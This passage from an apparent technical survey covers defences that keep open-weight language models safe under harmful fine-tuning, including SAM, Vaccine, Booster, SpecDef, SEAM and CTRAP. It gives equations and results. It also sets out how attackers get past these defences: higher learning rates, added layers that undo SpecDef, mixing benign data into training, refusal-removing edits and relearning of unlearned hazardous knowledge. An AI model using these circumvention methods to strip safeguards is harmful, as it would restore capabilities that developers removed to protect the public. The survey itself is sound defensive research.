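Reported results for the same defences also differ between papers. In the PATCHER team's tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 91.2% with TAR and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. The models in those tests had no prior safety training, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues started from a model that already refused harmful requests, which may explain part of the gap between the two papers' results. With Booster, 8% to 14% of answers were harmful in Sanyal and colleagues' main tests, compared with 43% to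 64% in the PATCHER team's tests with BeaverTails data. The models, attacks and judges all differed, and both teams had a competing method of their own.

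## Training against small changes to weights and activations

TAR and PATCHER simulate dozens or hundreds of attack steps. Another approach, which takes less compute, is to choose a small distance and train the model to behave well after any change to its weights or activations within that distance. The developer can estimate the worst such change from one gradient, without running an attack. This approach assumes that a model's behaviour close to its released weights predicts its behaviour after a long fine-tuning run, which may move the weights much further.

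### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Most of these defences adapt a method that had nothing to do with attackers. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted image classifiers to do better on new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \delta)$$

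Suppose two sets of weights both have a loss of 0, but moving a distance $\delta$ away raises the loss to $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ for the first and $50\delta^2$ for the second. Within a radius of $\rho = 0.1$, their worst losses are 0.005 and 0.5, so SAM's objective is lower for the first, which lies in a flatter region.

Each update has two steps. The training program first finds the change $\hat\delta$ that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones:

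$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|} \qquad\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t + \hat\delta)$$

This treats $\hat\delta$ as fixed, although it depends on $\theta_t$. The set of allowed changes doesn't depend on $\theta_t$, so Danskin's theorem supports treating $\hat\delta$ as fixed as long as it is close to the true worst change. SAM needs two gradients per update instead of one. In one of Foret and colleagues' tests, it reduced a network's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%.

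Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM to unlearning, which trains a model to lose selected knowledge. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

where the forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the unwanted material, $\ell_r$ is a retain loss, as in TAR, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They added SAM to the unlearning method NPO, removed hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-weight model, and then fine-tuned the model on a few examples of what it had lost. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was:

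| Relearning attack | NPO | NPO with SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM helped against every attack, but fine-tuning on 60 examples still undid most of the unlearning. Three passes over 20 examples, which is as much training as one pass over 60, undid much less of it in the SAM model. PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. SAM lowered MMLU accuracy only from 44% to 42%, but a different unlearning method, RMU, kept it at about 57%.

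With $\rho$ at 0.001, SAM gave little protection, and at 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning, so Fan and colleagues used 0.01. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that process images as well as text.

### Vaccine and T-Vaccine

Changing a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ changes its output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, so a developer can imitate the effect of fine-tuning by changing the activations directly. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) do this during safety training in *Vaccine*. They had found that the more harmful examples a fine-tuning dataset contained, the further fine-tuning moved a model's activations on its original safety data. They suspected that this movement broke the safeguard.

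Let $e_l$ be the output of layer $l$, $f_l$ the layer's usual computation and $\epsilon_l$ the added change, so that $e_l = f_l(e_{l-1}) + \epsilon_l$. For $N$ harmful requests $x_i$ with safe answers $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, \epsilon;\, x_i, y_i)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the safe answer, $\epsilon$ collects the changes to all the layers, and $\rho$ limits their combined length. As in SAM, one gradient gives the approximate worst change:

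$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} L}{\|(\nabla_{e_1} L, \ldots, \nabla_{e_L} L)\|}$$

Training then computes a second gradient with these changes in place and uses it to update the weights. This takes twice as long as ordinary training and needs no examples of harmful answers. The direction of the change matters. Random noise strong enough to have even a small effect on safety reduced accuracy on the customer's task from about 94% to 74%, while Vaccine achieved a lower rate of harmful answers than random noise did, with 93.6% accuracy.

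Vaccine is an alignment-stage defence, applied before a customer's fine-tuning begins. Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, most of them from a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model gave harmful answers 42.8% of the time with Vaccine and 52.6% with ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful examples, the rates were closer, at 56.6% and 60.0%. The model with ordinary safety training was a weak baseline, since it gave harmful answers 48.6% of the time even after fine-tuning on clean data.

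*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that perturbing every layer was counterproductive. Perturbing only about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, instead of all of them, reduced harmful answers after an attack from 23.8% to 14.6%. The paper's method, T-Vaccine, trains and perturbs eight layers at each step, chosen at random but favouring layers where harmful examples produce large gradients. Training only eight layers at a time reduced memory use from 34 to 23 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card. With 40% harmful data, 48.3% of answers were harmful under T-Vaccine, compared with 59.9% under Vaccine and 79.2% under ordinary safety training.

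### Latent adversarial training

Vaccine looks for activation changes that make the safe answer less likely. Latent adversarial training can instead look for changes that produce a particular harmful answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, call this the targeted version. Split the model into early layers $f$, which turn a request $x$ into activations, and later layers $g$, which turn activations into an answer. The adversary and the developer then solve

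$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big) \qquad\qquad \min_\theta \; L\big(g(f(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big)$$

where $\tilde y$ is the harmful answer, $y$ is the safe one and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The adversary uses projected gradient descent, so it takes several steps where Vaccine takes one. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the network, and only at the positions of the request's tokens.

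The main tests used jailbreaks. One of these inserts the beginning of a harmful answer at the start of the model's reply, and it worked on Llama-3-8B 48.8% of the time. Refusal training reduced this to 13.5%. Adding latent adversarial training, together with a similar method that perturbs the input embeddings, reduced it to 6.8%. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

These results show that training against changed activations can protect against unusual inputs, but they provide little evidence about protection against fine-tuning, which can change every layer and affects the answer's tokens as well as the request's. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models needed more examples to relearn knowledge that the method had helped remove. They also used the method to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

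### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, return to changes in the weights, and simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning. Let $f(\theta)$ now be the loss on safe answers and $h(\theta)$ the loss on harmful answers. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracket measures how much the harmful loss falls when the weights move a distance $\alpha$ in the attacker's preferred direction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises this fall. Huang and colleagues use the first-order approximation, which needs three gradients per update:

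$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\Big[\nabla f(\theta_t) + \lambda\big(\nabla h(\theta_t) - \nabla h(\theta_t - \alpha\,\hat g)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat g$ is the harmful gradient scaled to length 1. An earlier version of the method maximised the harmful loss after the simulated step, but the loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word.

For small $\alpha$, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\|\nabla h(\theta)\|$, so Booster mainly reduces the norm of the harmful gradient. SAM does something similar in unlearning, where the worst nearby forget loss is approximately $\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$. If the attacker's loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed, both methods penalise the same gradient norm.

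The harmful loss can have a small gradient even where the loss itself is low. In the one-weight example, where the attacker minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$, a step of 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by 0.295 from a released weight of 0, but by only 0.095 from a weight of 2. The penalty on its own would therefore push the released weight towards the attacker's goal, and only the loss on safe answers counteracts this. Something like this may explain a result that Huang and colleagues found strange. Ordinary safety training raised the loss on harmful answers from about 1.6 to 3.9, but Booster raised it only to 1.7. The Booster model still refused at release, and its harmful loss then fell much more slowly during the attack.

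### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine changes how the developer computes the gradient on safe answers, and Booster adds a separate term, so a developer can use both in the same update. Huang and colleagues tested the combination in the Booster paper with a small safety dataset. The average share of harmful answers across attacks of different sizes was 41.2% with both methods, 45.1% with Booster alone and 62.1% with Vaccine alone.

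*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu et al., 2026) tested a similar hybrid. In its threat model, a customer hides some harmful examples in an otherwise benign dataset and uploads it to a fine-tuning service. The provider controls only the safety training and never sees the customer's data. In the experiment, however, all 500 of the customer's examples were harmful.

The researchers asked each attacked Llama-2-7B model ten harmful questions. They counted how many it refused and had OpenAI's moderation tool score the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. Before the attack, every model refused all ten.

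| Defence | Moderation score after attack | Refusals after attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 50% |
| Hybrid | 0.315 | 20% |
| Hybrid, repeated run | 0.329 | 40% |

The hybrid's answers were the safest on average, although it refused less often than Booster alone. A model that doesn't refuse can still give a vague or harmless answer. Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing activations mainly affects what the model writes, while Booster's term mainly preserves refusals. Stronger activation changes generally lowered the moderation score, which reached 0.221 at the highest setting, but strengthening Booster's term had no consistent effect on refusals.

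The evidence for a trade-off is weak. The difference between 50% and 20% is five refusals versus two, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.35$). A second run of the same hybrid gave four refusals. Booster's part of the training may also have done very little. Akram and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, whereas the Booster paper used 5 and found that even 0.1 gave much weaker protection. Akram and colleagues didn't test a model with ordinary safety training, so they can't rule out that their "Booster only" model was nearly the same as one.

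### Leaving the neighbourhood

The Booster paper's tests show how well protection near the released weights carries over to longer and more harmful fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, making 20 passes over the data in batches of ten. The share of harmful answers afterwards was:

| Customer's data | Gradient steps | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
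| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 examples, none harmful | 2,000 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 2,000 | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 2,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 2,000 | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |
| 500 examples, 10% harmful | 1,000 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 5,000 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

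Booster simulates one step and still made a large difference after 2,000 steps, so the assumption has some support. But after 5,000 steps, Vaccine's benefit had almost disappeared, and half of the answers with Booster were harmful. In fine-tuning on a set of general instructions, which took about 7,000 steps, Booster reduced harmful answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%, and Vaccine did slightly worse than ordinary safety training.

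These attacks were also fairly mild. They all used LoRA, as did the tests of T-Vaccine and the hybrid. The learning rate was 0.00001, one fiftieth of the rate the developers used for safety training. A customer of a fine-tuning service may have to accept such settings, but an attacker with the weights can search for more effective ones. One example in *TamperBench* runs a single LoRA attack in 50 configurations.

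Updating all the weights moves a model outside the region where the developer checked its behaviour much sooner than LoRA does. Suppose each step changes every trained number by about 0.00001. With 25 million LoRA numbers, one step covers a distance of $0.00001 \times \sqrt{25{,}000{,}000} = 0.05$, or half of Booster's simulated step of 0.1. With 7 billion weights, it covers about 0.84, more than eight times the simulated step. Distances in LoRA's matrices and in the full weights aren't strictly comparable, and successive steps partly cancel out, but several hundred full-parameter steps will probably still take the model far outside the checked region.

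Flatness can still delay an attack. Suppose the attacker's gradient has a length of 0.01 within 0.1 of the released weights, and 1 beyond that. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step covers 0.0001, so it takes 1,000 steps to leave the flat region. A customer who takes a few hundred steps at this rate stays inside it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker leaves after 100 steps, and each later step is 100 times as long.

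The delay also depends on the optimiser. The Booster tests used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If all the data are harmful, making every gradient ten times smaller therefore hardly changes the steps. In a mostly benign dataset, the benign gradients largely determine that typical size, so harmful examples with smaller gradients lose most of their influence. This may be one reason Booster works best when the harmful share is small.

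Training for a larger neighbourhood can make the defence fail. When Huang and colleagues increased Booster's simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of harmful answers after the attack rose from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than with no defence. They suggest that training became unstable and that such a large step no longer resembled real fine-tuning. A single gradient describes the loss well only near the point where it is computed. To follow an attack further, the program has to recompute the gradient along the way, which again requires the extra computation of simulating many steps.

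## Making harmful fine-tuning slow or destructive

Booster and SAM flatten the attacker's loss near the released weights, but an attacker can often cross a flat region by raising the learning rate. A developer can instead try to make high learning rates unusable, so that the attacker would have to take tiny steps. Under other proposals, harmful training would ruin the model's general abilities, so that a successful attack yields nothing useful.

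### Curvature and the speed of gradient descent

The curvature of a loss in a given direction is the rate at which its slope changes as the weights move in that direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. For a bowl-shaped loss, the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$, are the largest and smallest curvatures. Their ratio $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is the condition number.

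A loss with two weights shows why this ratio matters:

$$L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_1^2 + \kappa\,\theta_2^2\big)$$

Each gradient step multiplies $\theta_1$ by $1-\eta$ and $\theta_2$ by $1-\kappa\eta$. If the learning rate $\eta$ is above $2/\kappa$, $\theta_2$ grows at every step and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which makes progress along the shallow direction slow. The best fixed rate, $2/(\kappa+1)$, multiplies the distance to the minimum by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ at each step. When the condition number $\kappa$ is 10, this factor is 0.82, and cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 23 steps. When $\kappa$ is 100, the factor is 0.98 and it takes about 230.

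An attacker can remove the difference in curvature by rescaling the coordinates. If they replace $\theta_2$ with $u = \sqrt{\kappa}\,\theta_2$, the loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2 + u^2)$, and a single step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum. AdamW does something similar automatically, because it scales each weight's gradient separately. This scaling fails when the steep direction involves several weights at once. Suppose the curvature is 100 when two weights rise together and 1 when one rises as the other falls. The loss is symmetric in the two weights, so scaling them separately doesn't help. Curvature-aware optimisers estimate more of the loss's shape during training than AdamW does.

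### Immunising linear models

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use condition numbers to define what it means to immunise a model against a harmful task. Their model has a feature extractor, a square matrix $\theta$ that turns each input into features. The attacker leaves $\theta$ fixed and trains a linear classifier on those features by gradient descent on the squared error. If the rows of $X_H$ are the attacker's inputs, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is

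$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\, \theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H$$

The ordinary task has a Hessian $H_P$ of the same form. A model counts as immunised if its extractor makes the condition number of $H_H$ much larger than it would be on the raw inputs, doesn't increase the condition number of $H_P$, and keeps the model accurate on the ordinary task.

Zheng and colleagues train for this by adding two penalties to the ordinary loss. For a matrix $S$ with smaller dimension $p$ and $k$ nonzero singular values, the penalties are

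$$R_{\text{well}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|S\|_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2p}\|S\|_F^2 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2k}\|S\|_F^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

Here $\|S\|_2$ is the largest singular value, and $\|S\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values. $R_{\text{well}}$ is half the gap between the largest square and the average square, so it is zero when all the singular values are equal. $R_{\text{ill}}$ is small when the smallest square is far below the average. For singular values of 10 and 1, $R_{\text{well}}$ is 24.75 and $R_{\text{ill}}$ is about 0.04. Training applies $R_{\text{ill}}$ to the harmful task and $R_{\text{well}}$ to the ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on $R_{\text{well}}$ alone lowers the condition number and a small enough step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone raises it, but the proof doesn't cover steps that combine both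 penalties with the ordinary loss.

How far immunisation can go depends on how the two datasets differ. It is impossible if their main directions of variation line up perfectly and their curvatures in those directions are in the same proportions, because every extractor then gives both tasks the same condition number. Zheng and colleagues argue that aligned directions alone make it impossible, but this is too strong. For example, if the ordinary task has curvatures of 100 and 1 in two shared directions and the harmful task has curvatures of 2 and 1, an extractor that shrinks the first direction tenfold divides the curvature there by 100 in both tasks. The ordinary task's condition number falls from 100 to 1, while the harmful task's rises from 2 to 50.

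In the experiments, the condition numbers moved in the intended directions:

| Model | Harmful task | Change in harmful condition number | Change in ordinary condition number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Predicting house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 |
| Linear | Recognising one MNIST digit | × 6.3 | × 0.15 |
| ResNet18 | Classifying cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 |
| ViT | Classifying cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 |

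ResNet18 and ViT are image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They aren't linear, so the theory doesn't apply to them directly. ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while ViT's rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. An earlier method, IMMA, made both tasks harder in the linear tests.

These results apply to a weak attacker. In the linear setting, an attacker can compute the best classifier from a formula instead of using gradient descent, and the condition number then hardly matters if the computation is accurate enough. An attacker with open weights can also retrain the feature extractor.

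### Steep gradients and plateaus

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object that a large condition number, though necessary for slow training, is not sufficient. The usual convergence formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, and the actual error can be much lower.

For example, in the loss with two weights, suppose $\kappa = 100$ and the learning rate is 0.01. An attacker who starts at $(0, 1)$ has a gradient of length 100 and reaches the minimum in one step. An attacker who starts at $(1, 0)$ has a gradient of length 1 and needs about 460 steps to cut the error a hundredfold. The condition number is the same in both cases, but the second attacker starts where the slope is gentler.

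Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the remaining error. For a range of learning rates and $\kappa > 2$, it has the form

$$L(\theta_t) - L^* \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3t}\big(L(\theta_0) - L^*\big) \;-\; c\sum_i w_i\,\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $c$ and the $w_i$ are positive numbers that depend on the learning rate and the curvature. A large $\kappa$ keeps the first term high, but large gradients anywhere along the attacker's path can cancel it. A developer therefore also needs a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is high but its gradient is small. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and gradients computed on the whole dataset, neither of which holds when someone fine-tunes a language model.

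Under the same assumptions, a high plateau is possible only if some directions are almost flat, because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 \ge \sigma_{\min}\big(L(\theta) - L^*\big)$$

For example, if the loss is 2 above its minimum and the gradient has length 0.01, the smallest curvature can be at most 0.000025.

BECON adds three terms to ordinary safety training. The plateau term is like Booster's penalty but gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. The other two terms are meant to increase the condition number. BECON splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient as a proxy for curvature that takes little compute. One term pushes the smallest of these values down, and the other pushes the largest up. Pushing up the largest conflicts with the plateau term, which is designed to keep harmful gradients small.

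Even so, the combination worked best. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on grade-school maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. The share of harmful answers was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with only the curvature terms added, 10.4% with only the plateau term and 3.7% with all three.

BECON's protection weakened against an attacker who used only harmful data and trained for longer. After 5 passes over the data, 1.0% of BECON's answers were harmful, compared with 42.6% for TAR. BECON's rate rose to 27.5% after 20 passes and 50.2% after 50. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased harmful answers from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

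### SpecDef

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, consider three ways to slow an attacker. A developer could place the weights near a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find. Moving the weights far from the attacker's goal has also worked poorly, because a pre-trained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss.

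The Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute, so they work with the weight matrices. The largest singular value of a weight matrix $W$ is the most that it can stretch any input. Their bound has the form

$$\sigma_{\max}(\text{Hessian}) \;\ge\; a\,\sigma_{\max}(W)$$

where $a$ depends on the other layers and on how well their main directions line up with those of $W$. If they line up badly, $a$ is close to zero and the bound says little. For this reason, the method may have to change several singular values in several layers.

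SpecDef (spectral deformation) multiplies selected singular values by a large number $\alpha$ and inserts another matrix that cancels the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but training becomes unstable. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1. With $\alpha$ = 1,000,000, SpecDef replaces that layer with a weight of 1,000,000 followed by a weight of 0.000001. AdamW typically moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one step can change the small weight from 0.000001 to 0.000011, and the layer then multiplies its input by 11. In the original model, the same step would have changed the weight from 1 to 1.00001. The attacker could use a much lower learning rate, but many language models learn nothing at rates below about 0.000001.

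Applying SpecDef requires no training and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. With multipliers of up to 100,000, SpecDef changed Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Rosati and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already lost hazardous biology knowledge through unlearning. They applied SpecDef to the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers and then tried to teach the knowledge back. A run normally ended when accuracy on the biology questions passed 60% or when training diverged, meaning that perplexity had doubled. They also tried three optimisers that take account of the loss's shape, Muon, AdaHessian and Sophia. The ranges below show the average final accuracy at different learning rates:

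| Optimiser | No SpecDef | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 10,000 | $\alpha$ = 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 62–66% | 22–42% | 19–22% | Not given |
| AdaHessian | 62–66% | 22–47% | 19–23% | Not given |
| Sophia | 58–63% | 19–25% | Not given | Not given |
| Muon | 29–61% | 53–62% | 41–50% | 33–40% |

Every optimiser diverged with a large enough multiplier, but Muon was the hardest to stop. At a multiplier of 10,000, AdamW ended below the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, while Muon recovered a good part of the knowledge before most of its runs diverged.

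In a separate test, the attacker trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers. A multiplier of 10,000 stopped only some runs. At 1,000,000, every run diverged and the harmfulness score stayed below 5%. For GPT-OSS-20B, which the attacker fine-tuned with LoRA, 10,000 was enough to make every run diverge.

Smaller multipliers sometimes helped the attacker. Without SpecDef, the attack on GPT-OSS-20B took 580 steps to reach its target score at the lowest learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000, it took about 16 steps, although at least one of the runs diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that the defence makes gradients larger, which speeds up training as long as it remains stable. Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar objection to relying on curvature alone.

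SpecDef also blocks training on any data, harmful or not. A hospital fine-tuning the model on its own records would see it diverge, just as an attacker would. Rosati and colleagues suggest that a later method might target the singular values that matter most for harmful data.

### How cheaply an attacker can restore fast training

The same paper proves that an informed attacker can undo SpecDef and a broad class of related defences. Suppose the network has $n$ layers and the largest singular value in any of them is $M$. For any whole number $k$, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

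$$M^{1/k} \quad \text{by adding at most } (k-1)\,n \text{ linear layers}$$

without changing the model's outputs. If the defender has raised $M$ to 1,000,000, doubling the number of layers brings it down to 1,000, and a sixfold increase brings it down to 10. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to $k$, while the $k$ they need grows only with the logarithm of $M$. To get back to 10 after the defender raises $M$ another thousandfold, to a billion, the attacker needs nine times the original number of layers instead of six.

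In tests, attackers needed only modest extra computing resources to undo SpecDef. When it covered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker could restore training by adding one layer at a multiplier of 100,000, or three at a billion. Rosati and colleagues then defended nearly every layer of a model with 360 million weights. To undo a multiplier of 100,000, the attacker had to make the defended model about four times as large. At 10 million, the attack raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An ordinary graphics card can handle that, but the same proportional increases would be a larger obstacle for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

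A companion theorem shows why the result applies beyond SpecDef. If the inputs are bounded and everything in the network other than the weight matrices, such as activation functions and normalisation, has bounded first and second derivatives, then only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on extreme curvature and leaves the model's outputs unchanged must therefore enlarge the matrices' singular values, and the attacker can reverse this change. The basic proof covers simple feed-forward networks, and Rosati and colleagues extend it to other common architectures under further assumptions.

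The paper concludes that every defence that works by lengthening the attacker's training is vulnerable to this attack. This goes further than its theorem, because the paper sets aside defences that rely on local minima or distance on the basis of earlier research, without proving that they must fail. The attack only restores the speed at which the original model could learn, so if that model lacked the hazardous knowledge, the attacker would still have to find suitable data and train the model on it. The theorem doesn't cover defences that make harmful training destructive instead of slow, or those that keep part of the model out of the attacker's reach.

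Rosati and colleagues recommend curvature control for what they call the safety regime, where the aim is to prevent accidental loss of safeguards and nobody is trying to defeat the defense. But a user who loses safeguards by accident is usually fine-tuning for a legitimate purpose, and SpecDef would block that fine-tuning too.

### Making harmful training destroy the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduce SEAM, the method that Feng and colleagues combined with TokenBuncher. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient on harmful examples, $g_a$, points away from the gradient on benign ones, $g_b$. Its objective is

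$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \beta\,\frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the harmful and benign losses. When it is negative, a small gradient step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss. The unlearning term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more along the way. The refusal term trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

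The gradient of the cosine involves second derivatives, which SEAM estimates by moving the weights slightly and measuring how each gradient changes. The cosine term roughly triples the training time.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. They measured general ability as the average score on four tests, where the original model scored 51.6%:

| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
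| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the two highest rates, the model produced strings of disconnected words, and fifty passes over 10,000 recovery examples didn't repair the model. The damage is a limited penalty, because an attacker with open weights can keep the original download and start again with a gentler attack.

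Gentler attacks sometimes had partial success. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its ability is above 30%. No attack in their main tests on Llama-2-7B met both thresholds, but some attacks in other tests did. A defended Llama model with 3 billion weights reached 17.5% harmfulness with an ability of 40.4%. When the attacker used categories of harm that SEAM's training had left out, the lowest learning rate produced 11.7% harmfulness and left ability almost intact at 49.7%. Undefended models were far more harmful under the same attacks.

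An obvious way to attack a model defended by SEAM is to also train it on ordinary tasks, so that it keeps its general ability. Wang and colleagues tried two versions of this attack. In the first, harmful examples made up 20% of an otherwise ordinary dataset. The defended model scored 50.8% on ability and 9.5% on harmfulness, while harmfulness without SEAM was 76.6%. The model's ability didn't collapse, but it still resisted most of the harmful training. The second version added a loss on ordinary tasks to a purely harmful attack. As the weight of that loss rose from 0 to 0.2, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and ability from 42.7% to 44.6%, both in the attacker's favour. Wang and colleagues didn't test higher weights, and they leave attacks designed to preserve capabilities to future work.

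SEAM offers almost no protection against abliteration-style edits, which remove refusals without gradient updates. One such attack succeeded 98% of the time with SEAM and 99% without it. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 36%.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, specify the collapse directly. They argue that selective unlearning fails because a capable model can quickly relearn what it lost. In their tests, two unlearning methods had lost their effect after about 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning. CTRAP instead prepares the model to lose all its abilities. It simulates one step of harmful training, as Booster does, and minimises

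$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{collapse}}$ is low when the model repeats one fixed token, such as "error", in reply to ordinary conversation. The released model behaves normally, but a harmful step is meant to push it towards that repetition.

Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning and take this as a sign that the trap has activated. But by their formula, the loss should fall as a model collapses, so either the formula or the description must be backwards.

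Mixing benign data into the attack also made the harmful loss fall more slowly and the trap act more gradually. Adding ordinary conversation trains the model to give normal replies, which opposes the collapse. Whether the model becomes harmful before it becomes useless then depends on the mixture, and the attacker can try many mixtures.

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method called self-degraded defence, which trains the model to answer harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant text. They report that malicious fine-tuning then greatly reduces the model's general ability, leaving it unable to follow harmful instructions. Here too, an attacker could counteract this loss by adding ordinary instructions and good answers to the training data. Defences of this kind work only if harmful learning and general ability stay in conflict even when the attacker optimises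 both, which is much harder to achieve than making one harmful gradient point in the wrong direction for the attacker at release.

### Gates that block harmful gradients

The Unidirectional Safety Gate, from *Gradient Immunity*, is meant to stop harmful examples from changing most of the model at all. It consists of two fixed layers after the last of the model's main processing layers. For a hidden state $h$, written as a row of numbers, the first layer outputs

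$$O(h) = (h W h^\top)\, h$$

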